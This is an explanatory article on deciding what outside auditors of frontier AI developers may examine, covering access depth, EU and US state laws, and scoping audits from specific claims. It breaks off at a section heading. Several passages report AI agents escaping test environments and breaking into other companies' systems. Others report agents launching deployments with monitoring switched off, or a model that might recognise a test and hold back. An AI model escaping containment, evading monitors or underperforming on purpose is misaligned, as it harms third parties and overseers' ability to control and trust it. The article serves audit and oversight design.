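# Deciding what outside auditors of frontier AI may examine

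## What an outside audit covers and who sets its limits

An outside audit of an AI company is a systematic examination of its models, records, practices or premises by people who do not work for it. Most of the debate about such audits concerns companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which develop frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Some auditors work for non-profits such as METR, which measures how far models can carry out substantial tasks on their own. Others work for specialist firms such as Irregular, which tests models' hacking skills, or for governments. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the defence think tank RUSI.

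No outsider sees everything a developer has. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice at the end of 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, while only a select few had earlier or greater access. Secrecy is one reason. Cost is another, and it would force even a willing company to choose what auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues estimate that auditing a single system over some weeks or months costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, and that continuous, specialised checking costs several million dollars a year, though they call these figures very uncertain.

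### What a developer could open

An outside audit could examine the model, a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. But customers usually use a model as part of a system that adds a user interface, safety filters and connections to data. Hurel and colleagues point out that one model can be used in many systems with different risks.

A developer also has more models than its website lists, including preview builds for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and research models that stay inside the company. Training produces checkpoints, which are saved states of a model at particular moments. Staff may use a model within the company before its release, or without ever releasing it, which is called internal deployment. Developers also make helpful-only versions, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025)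 describes as models that answer any request, even a harmful one. Auditors want these because when a public model declines to explain a dangerous experiment, they can't tell whether it could have explained it.

An audit can also cover the software around the model: the standing instructions it receives, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and the routing that sends different users' questions to different models. For records, Brundage and colleagues list test results with their prompts and scoring rules, training documentation, logs of computing use, incident reports, board minutes, and the messages in which staff approved a release. An auditor can interview employees, ask managers for signed statements, or sit in on meetings. An audit can also extend to the data centres, which house the chips and may store the weights. Access to a data centre can mean visiting the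 building or examining records of what ran there.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

Brundage and colleagues distinguish between evaluation, verification and audit, terms that people often use interchangeably. In their usage, an evaluation can measure a company's practices as well as a model, but in everyday use it is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is broader. A qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, normally using both evaluation and verification, and gives others grounds to rely on the result.

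Suppose a company announces that it tested a model for dangerous biological knowledge before release and found little. An outsider who asks the model biology questions is evaluating it. One who checks the logs to see whether the company ran the tests it reports, and on the model it released, is verifying a claim. An auditor would probably do both, then find out who approved the release and whether the decision followed the company's published policy.

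Outside auditors need to see different things depending on whether they run their own tests or review the developer's. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it adversarially to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organisations outside the major developers could have repeated the work, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them. The review was useful, but the assessors had no experiment of their own to compare with OpenAI's.

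### Scope, depth and publication

Anyone arranging an audit must decide its scope, access depth and publication terms, which are easily confused. Scope is the set of models, evaluations, records, sites and questions that the audit covers. Access depth is how much of each item the auditor may see or do. Access to a model ranges from black-box (inputs and outputs only) through grey-box (some of the internals) to white-box (all of the internals, including the weights). Depth also varies for other items. For example, an auditor may get a summary of an incident report or the report itself, and a guided tour of a data centre or its usage logs. Publication terms are the rules on what the auditor may tell others.

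Larkfield, an invented developer, has three models. Model A is on sale to the public. Model B, its successor, is still in training. Model C is a research model that only Larkfield's engineers use, mostly to write code, and it has wide permissions on the company's network. Larkfield trains its models in a data centre it owns, East, and serves its customers from one it rents, West. An auditor comes to find out whether Larkfield's models could help an amateur break into a company's computers.

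| What changes | What the auditor examines | What the public report contains |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Model A, through questions and answers | Model A gave little help in these tests |
| Wider scope | Models A and C, through questions and answers | Model A gave little help; Model C gave a great deal |
| Greater depth | Model A, plus its helpful-only version | Model A has the skill, and its safeguards hold it back |
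| Greater depth, tighter publication terms | Model A, plus its helpful-only version | Model A gave little help in these tests |
| A site added | Model A, plus the chip counts and usage logs at East | Model A gave little help; East did more computing than Larkfield's declared projects explain |

The first and fourth reports look identical to an outside reader, although the fourth auditor knows much more. Scope and depth also cannot substitute for each other. Larkfield could put all three models in scope but offer only a manager's signed statement about Model C. Even if it handed over every weight of Model A, the auditor would still know nothing about Model C. Adding West instead of East would show the auditor how Larkfield serves its customers, but not its training runs.

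An investigation in 2026 was limited in all three ways: in scope, in depth and in what it could publish. In July, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance. They could read transcripts of what the agents had done but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Relaxing one of these limits would not have relaxed the others. For example, permission to query the model would not have let the researchers go beyond the seven questions, and they would have had the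 same evidence even if OpenAI had no right to redact the report.

### Four ways to fix the scope

The developer often chooses what an outside audit covers. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, holds that developers may bring in assessors at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful results. This is reasonable because the developer knows what it has built and where experts' limited time would be most useful. OpenAI takes roughly this approach. By default, it gives assessors models that are public or ready for production, and it adds helpful-only models or non-public information where an evaluation needs them. But a company that chooses what outsiders test can steer them, deliberately or not, towards what it already understands and away from what it would rather not discuss.

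Where the outsider has some leverage, the two sides negotiate. Brundage and colleagues say this usually results in a bespoke, confidential contract whose terms the public seldom sees. The Hugging Face investigation is an exception, because the investigators published its boundaries. Redwood Research, a non-profit that took part alongside METR, says their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. Nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards, which had been going on since May, or the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July.

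Negotiated terms can change once work begins. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that the Hugging Face investigation was originally planned for two days, and that a fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the last of three visits, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine the Astra model before release and cut the scope of its work, but then got only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A voluntary standard among evaluators says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The Hugging Face case suggests that this is slightly too strong, since the investigators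 got more than the original plan allowed, though OpenAI had to agree to each extension. Reuters also found developers and evaluators arguing in October 2026 over who controls the text of reports, weeks after both Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence.

A law can set the scope, in which case whoever drafts its definitions makes the choice instead of the two parties. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", but Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face breach did not count as one. The statute ties the term to death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. NPR reported in September 2026 that no law yet required third-party evaluation of frontier models or specified how extensive it should be.

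Finally, the auditor may choose what to examine, in one of two senses. In the first, anyone with an account can test a public product and publish what they find. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), following work by Mökander, distinguishes this narrow kind of audit, which tests a system's outputs and needs no approval from its provider, from a broad kind that depends on the company's cooperation. At Larkfield, an outside tester can freely examine Model A as customers see it, but nothing else. In the second sense, an auditor inside the company has authority to examine any system, process or decision. Brundage and colleagues reserve that authority for the upper end of their scale of assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can support, and they thought it at least very difficult to achieve in early 2026. Short of that, they want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as they go,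 since important problems may come to light only once the work has started.

Real arrangements mix these routes. For example, a law might require an audit of every public model and leave the two sides to negotiate the rest.

### How a true finding can mislead

The choice of scope matters partly because one part of a company is often not a fair sample of the whole. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a company's overall risk from one part of it, and they describe several ways this can happen. The simplest is to examine only the most visible or best-behaved model. Even if an auditor correctly reports that Larkfield's Model A is well controlled, a reader can't conclude that Larkfield as a whole is well controlled, because the finding doesn't cover Model C.

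The same error can occur with a single model. If Larkfield gives Model A a new tool or loosens a filter the week after the audit, the weights stay the same but the finding no longer describes what customers use. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm when other software chains its answers into a long series of actions. Larkfield may also guard its public service well but store the weights at East with weak security, so that a thief could run Model A without any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

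The Hugging Face incident shows how much an audit confined to public models can miss. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Redwood Research estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the released model involved, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. An audit of public models might have found some sign of trouble, since one of them took part, but it could not have examined the model responsible for most of the activity.

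Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important level of analysis, including its models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from a larger market for audits, so their view of how much auditing the world needs deserves some caution. Their argument about scope does not depend on that view. They accept that an audit may concentrate on one component, but they ask the auditor to relate the conclusion to the rest of the company and state the assumptions under which that component represents the whole.

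## What the law requires developers to open

As of December 2026, where a developer does business determines what it must open to outside examination. In the European Union, the European Commission can demand documents and then access to the model itself. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2028. California and New York require developers to publish and report on their safety practices, but a developer can refuse an outside auditor without breaking either state's frontier AI law. No federal statute in the United States requires frontier developers to admit outside auditors.

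| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | Commission's enforcement powers: August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Audits and most other duties: January 2028 |
| Models caught | General-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ training operations) | Above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | As in California | As in California |
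| Internal deployment | Disputed under the Act; covered by the voluntary Code of Practice | Covered through risk assessments and confidential summaries | Covered through risk plans and reports | Covered through the safety framework |
| Who may examine | The Commission and experts it appoints | No outside auditor; the state receives reports | No outside auditor; the state receives reports | An independent auditor hired by the developer |
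| What they can demand | Documents, further information, access to the model, source code | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports | Much the same as California | Evidence that the developer follows its own framework |
| What is exempt | Research and testing before release, to a disputed extent | Trade secrets and security details, in published documents | Academic research | Redacted material, in the public summary only |
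| Cost of refusal | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation; nothing for refusing an auditor | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations; nothing for refusing an auditor | Up to $3 million per violation |

### Which models the laws cover

All four laws start with a threshold for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The three states set their threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, as Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* notes.

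A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight for each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data therefore takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold for the EU's presumption but below all of the states' thresholds. Mondaq reports that only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ operations by mid-2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

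The states add a revenue test. Their heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. New York's original law defined a large developer by compute, but a later amendment narrowed the group by switching to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

Compute is fairly easy to count, but it doesn't measure what a company lets a model do. Larkfield's research model, Model C, has wide permissions on the company's network. If Larkfield trained it with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, it would still fall below every threshold in the table, and only a Commission designation could bring it within scope.

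If Model C is above the threshold, the law may cover it even while its developer uses it only internally. The gap between internal use and release can be long. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note that Anthropic had its Mythos Preview model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. They find that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on them. In Illinois, a developer's safety framework also has to address internal use, according to BillTrack50's *IL SB0315*.

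However, a report on a model gives officials much less than access to the model would. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to DLA Piper (2025). The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. State officials would therefore learn Larkfield's conclusions about Model C from Larkfield's own summary, but SB 53 gives them no right to test the model themselves.

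### What the European Commission can demand

The AI Act gives the Commission two main ways to inspect a developer. Under Article 91 it can request the documentation that the Act obliges developers to keep, plus any further information it needs to judge compliance. The Commission must state the purpose and legal basis of the request and set a deadline. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model if the documents were not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. A warning from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act, is one ground for such an investigation. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

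A developer that refuses, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, faces the fine in the table. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

These are the strongest access powers in any of the four laws, but Article 92 doesn't mention helpful-only versions, earlier checkpoints or how long an evaluation should last. It leaves the detailed arrangements, including how independent experts take part, to separate implementing rules adopted by the Commission. Neither article mentions entering a company's premises, so an official who wanted to count chips in a data centre would need another legal basis.

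The Code of Practice fills some of these gaps for companies that sign it. Developers of general-purpose models can use this voluntary document to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model, in addition to their own tests. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The Code is unusually specific about what outside evaluators can examine after release. Signatories agree to give them free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, which would often be a helpful-only model.

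The Code is much vaguer about the depth of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that it calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means in practice. Appropriate access may follow best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they match these three standards to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. The Code itself doesn't make this match, so a developer that only let an evaluator question the model and read its answers could argue that it had complied. The developer also picks the evaluator, so it keeps some control over scope, though less than it would have without the Code.

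### The dispute over tests before release

Much of what auditors would most like to see happens before a model's release, when the AI Act may not apply. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Yet Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. The incidents of summer 2026 made the tension between these provisions a practical problem.

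After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes the access to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, which gave the model a real internet connection instead of a simulated one.

Punto Informatico reports that some lawyers hold that the Act covers only models already on the market, which would exclude a model still in testing whatever it does. A Commission official told the outlet that the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase, but that the Act applies if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with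 the matter as saying that the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Commission's two possible arguments would let it examine different things. If the Act applies only after an escape, the Commission can investigate the accident but could not have asked to see the test environment beforehand. If developers must assess risks throughout development, the Commission can ask how a company contains its tests even when nothing has gone wrong.

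A weak point in the broader argument is that Article 55 binds "providers", which the Act defines as those who place a model on the market or put it into service. OpenAI had no plan to release the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Commission can answer that the Act's preamble says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but a preamble only guides how courts read the articles. The research exclusion also has an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", but an accidental escape fits this badly because the Act defines it as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory in order to gather data.

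The Commission has begun to use its powers without settling the point. Following the scientific panel's advice, it asked both companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. Until a court rules, someone drafting an audit scope can reasonably expect the Commission to ask about pre-release tests of any model that later reaches the EU market. They can also reasonably expect a developer to contest the same request about a model that never reaches that market.

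### What the American states require

In July 2025, a California Assembly committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required developers to undergo annual outside audits of their compliance with their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law doesn't require these audits and relies on disclosure instead. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

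Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, how they protect the model and who is responsible for what. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. Before deploying a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. A developer may lawfully report that outside evaluators played no role, but the report is still useful to an auditor because it makes the absence of outside testing public and provides a dated claim to check.

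New York's RAISE Act, as amended, is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and a heavily amended one on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final text dropped the third-party audit found in earlier drafts, lowered the fines and exempted academic research. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Some accounts still say New York requires an audit. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026), for instance, describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify, which conflicts with MultiState's account of the final text.

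Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make developers retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit checks whether a developer follows its safety framework. The public will get a redacted summary, while the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will get the full report, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Only the attorney general can bring a civil case. Particle News' *Illinois passes SB315 requiring annual third-party audits for frontier AI*, published shortly before the governor signed the bill, puts the maximum penalty at $3 million.

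The Illinois law would considerably change the scope of an audit of Larkfield. Because Larkfield's framework has to address internal use, the company could no longer keep Model C from the auditor by leaving it out of a contract. But Larkfield writes the framework, and if it commits to an easy test of hacking ability, the auditor may correctly find full compliance and learn little about how dangerous the model is. This kind of audit is closer to verification than to evaluation, which is why NPR, reporting two months after the signing, still found no law that required evaluation.

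TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected for a different reason. It told legislators that the bill would require "private actors to make highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reports. The complaint has some merit where a framework uses words like "adequate" or "reasonable", but less on questions such as whether a company ran a test before the date it promised. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

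### Licensed private verifiers

California has meanwhile regulated auditors without requiring audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under AB 1405, anyone who wants to sell or conduct an audit of compliance with California's AI rules after 1 January 2029 must first join a state register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes the conditions. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. Every report must state its scope and limitations, so a reader should at least be able to see what the auditor did not examine.

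The other law, SB 813, creates a higher, optional grade of auditor called an independent verification organisation. To qualify, an auditor must show a state agency that it has the expertise to assess the risks of AI models and a sound way of measuring them. Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) brought the timetable forward, so the agency must publish its criteria by 1 May 2027 and begin registering auditors by 1 December 2027.

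SB 813 grew out of a more ambitious idea, an opt-in scheme in which developers accept outside certification in return for partial protection from lawsuits. Keller Scholl summarises the scheme in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, which argues against it. The government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes and licenses private verifiers to judge whether developers meet them. A verifier whose clients fall short of the standards can lose its licence. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom and is one of the scheme's main advocates, argues that it would "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics, because technical experts would find out what a model can do and elected officials would decide what to permit. Competition between verifiers should also give them a reason to develop better tests.

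The scheme could also give auditors more control over what they examine. If a certificate greatly helped a developer in court, a verifier could withhold it until the developer opened Model C.

How well this works depends on the size of the reward, which shrank as SB 813 went through the legislature. The texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that an early draft made certification an affirmative defence, so a certified developer could have used its certificate to defeat a claim for injury or property damage. A later draft replaced this with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, which would have left the injured person to prove that a certified developer had been careless. The enacted law provides only that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, and it expressly allows developers to operate in California without hiring a verifier. A developer therefore has little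 to gain from a certificate and loses no legal right by going without one.

Scholl, an independent policy analyst, objects to the incentives verifiers would have. He mainly compares them to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid those agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency wouldn't give the top rating, the bank could go to another that would. The government certified the agencies, as it would the verifiers, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival, while a strict agency lost customers immediately. Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price. He adds that AI customers may not object, because some would see light oversight as a sign that a company was focusing on useful features.

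The comparison holds in the most important respect. SB 813 bars a verifier from accepting payment that depends on the result, but it doesn't stop a disappointed developer from hiring someone else the following year. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The objection also applies to mandatory audits, since developers in Illinois will choose and hire the auditors the law requires. Licensed verifiers may still be useful, but if they will do only the legal minimum, their usefulness depends largely on what that minimum contains. A rule that every audit must include internally deployed models and a helpful-only version would bind even a lenient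 verifier.

An obvious remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the developer. Scholl considers assigning verifiers at random but argues that this would destroy the competition that was supposed to improve their methods. That seems too hasty, because a state could preserve some competition on quality by giving more work to verifiers whose past evaluations had held up well. But someone would have to judge which evaluations had held up, and catastrophic failures are too rare to provide much of a record.

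### Proposals that are not yet law

California may take up this remedy. *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report published on 16 November 2026, recommends a much more demanding system than SB 813. One of the four experts behind it, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, proposed an early version of the private-verifier scheme in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommended system would make testing compulsory through training, development and deployment. It would therefore cover Larkfield's Model B while the model is still in training.

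UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verifiers would get sufficient access to models and would have to send regulators their unredacted findings. According to CalMatters, the state would license verifiers and consider assigning evaluations to them itself. The state would also shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a figure an auditor could check at a data centre.

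California's plan is not yet binding. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Rob Wiblin reports in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through on the plan. Wiblin supports it and considers a court challenge a bigger risk than an attempt by Congress to override state law.

At the federal level, access is still voluntary. A Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary regime for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much training compute brings a model within it, Mondaq reports. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Representative Lori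 Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model, so a government examiner would routinely review unreleased models.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside the companies. This would avoid the problem Scholl describes, in which auditors depend on the audited company for their next contract, but the government would have to recruit people with the necessary skills. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals would displace stronger state laws, so the Illinois audits could go ahead in 2028 whether or not Congress passes any of them.

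## Choosing which models, evaluations and records to include

The laws and promises that call for outside audits mostly leave the detailed scope to whoever arranges the audit. Illinois has auditors check a developer against a framework the developer wrote. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026 is vaguer. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it commits the companies to outside auditors but sets no technical standards for what the auditors must test. Whoever arranges an audit therefore has to choose which models, tests and records to include. It is safer to start from the claim the audit has to check, because starting from what the developer has ready will probably produce a list of whatever is easiest to show.

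### From a claim to a scope

The procedure has four steps:

1. State the claim precisely enough that evidence could prove it wrong.
2. List everything that could make it false, including things nobody has reason to suspect.
3. Decide which models, evaluations and records would reveal each problem on the list, and which of them the audit can afford to examine.
4. Record each thing the audit leaves out, with the reason.

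The second step should come before anyone discusses money or confidentiality. If the two sides agree on access first, they will be tempted to list only the problems auditors could find with that access. The two claims below, both about the invented developer Larkfield, need very different audits.

### A claim about one product

Larkfield sells Model A and tells customers that "this product does not help with cyberattacks". Taken literally, this is almost certainly false, since any model that can explain how a network works gives an attacker some help. The auditor and Larkfield need to agree on who might get help, with what, and compared with what. A testable version would be that a person with no hacking experience who uses Model A, through Larkfield's app or its programming interface, is no better at breaking into a company's network than they would be with a search engine. This version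 doesn't cover expert hackers, who might gain more from the model than amateurs do, so the auditor should record that it excludes them.

Several things could make the claim false. Model A's filters might fail when a user rephrases a request or spreads it over several chats. The model might refuse in the app but comply through the programming interface, where customers write their own standing instructions. Larkfield might have loosened the filters for one large customer, or given the model a tool that runs code. The evaluation could also be flawed. For example, the model might recognise a test and hold back, or the scoring might count a working attack as a failure.

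The auditor therefore needs Model A in every form that customers can buy, plus a helpful-only version. The model's written reasoning might show whether it deliberately underperformed on the tests, and reports of real misuse would show what happened outside them. METR (2026) had some of this material when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and the model's raw reasoning.

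The scope should also specify which checkpoint the auditor gets. An early one leaves more time for testing but may differ from the released model. Providing both an early checkpoint and the final launch candidate largely solves this problem. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI said that outside assessors had received both kinds for its o3 model. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI declined to name its testers.

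For this claim, the auditor can leave out Models B and C, the data centres and most of the board's papers. Model B is still in training and Model C is for Larkfield's engineers only, so neither can make a statement about Model A false unless Larkfield's software quietly sends some customers' questions to one of them. The auditor should check for that before excluding them.

### A claim about every model

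Larkfield also tells its investors that "no model in this company is used without monitoring". A single exception would disprove this, so the auditor has to look for exceptions and can't rely on a high average rate of monitoring. The auditor also needs to know how the claim's terms are defined. "Model" may or may not include old checkpoints, and "used" may or may not include training runs and tests. "Monitoring" could mean that software keeps a record, that software checks the record for trouble, or that a person gets an alert in time to act.

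OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why these definitions matter. In March, the company said that less than 0.1% of its internal coding agents' traffic went unmonitored, mostly in bespoke or local setups, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The break-in at Hugging Face four months later began during internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports. The March figure may have been accurate, but it covered only coding agents and not evaluations.

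The choice of which traffic to count also affected a later outside estimate. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research tried to estimate how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity the company monitored, as of 21 July. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring*, reports that 99.2% of traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. The estimate was only 75% to 94% for internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*. An auditor who looked only at Codex would have formed a much better impression of the monitoring. Eligibility is also a weaker measure than actual monitoring, because a system that could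 check an action may still fail to detect a problem with it.

An auditor can list the possible exceptions by going through a model's life stage by stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides it into research, where the company trains and tests models in isolated environments; internal deployment, where employees use them for practical work; and external deployment. For each stage at Larkfield, the auditor would ask which models run, on which machines, who can start them and how they are monitored. The list should also include work that agents start themselves, because Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI had launched deployments with monitoring turned off. The article also reports that the company plans to require a safety case for monitoring (a structured argument backed by evidence) for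 every category of workload.

Even after expanding its monitoring, OpenAI makes a narrower claim than Larkfield. In November it said that it monitored frontier models in "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, and most workloads for somewhat weaker models. This more careful claim is easier to audit, because the auditor knows where to look for gaps and can ask what the unmonitored models can do.

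The table compares the two scopes.

| | "This product does not help with cyberattacks" | "No model in this company is used without monitoring" |
|---|---|---|
| What would disprove it | Real help for an amateur through any form of the product | One unmonitored use of any model |
| Models | Model A in every form on sale, plus a helpful-only version | Models A, B and C, with their checkpoints and customer versions |
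| Evaluations | Hacking tasks, with and without filters | Harmless trial actions that should set off an alert |
| Records | Misuse reports, filter settings, full test transcripts | An inventory of models, computing logs, monitor settings, past alerts |
| People to interview | Staff who built and tested the filters | Engineers who run training, tests and internal tools |
| Sites | None | East, West and anywhere else that models run |
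| What the auditor can leave out | Models B and C, if no customer can reach them | Very little, since any omission could hide an exception |

An auditor with excellent hacking tests could do the first audit well but contribute almost nothing to the second, which mainly involves inventories and logs.

### Recording the exclusions

Brundage and colleagues ask auditors to report each exclusion with its rationale, and give inapplicability, limited resources and denial of access as examples. A reader should treat these reasons differently. Suppose the report on Model A contains three entries:

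- Model B: not examined, because customers cannot reach it.
- Attacks on industrial control systems: not examined, because no specialist was available.
- The version of Model A sold to a bank: not examined, because Larkfield refused access.

The first entry doesn't weaken the claim. The second narrows it, and another auditor could fill the gap later. The third should make the reader suspicious, because Larkfield knows what is in the bank's version and chose not to show it. If the report listed all three as "out of scope", the reader couldn't tell them apart.

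The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident recorded its limits fairly well. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the investigators stated the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and listed several exclusions, including OpenAI's own investigation and remediation. Readers therefore know not to cite the report as evidence that OpenAI fixed the problem.

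### What a narrow scope misses

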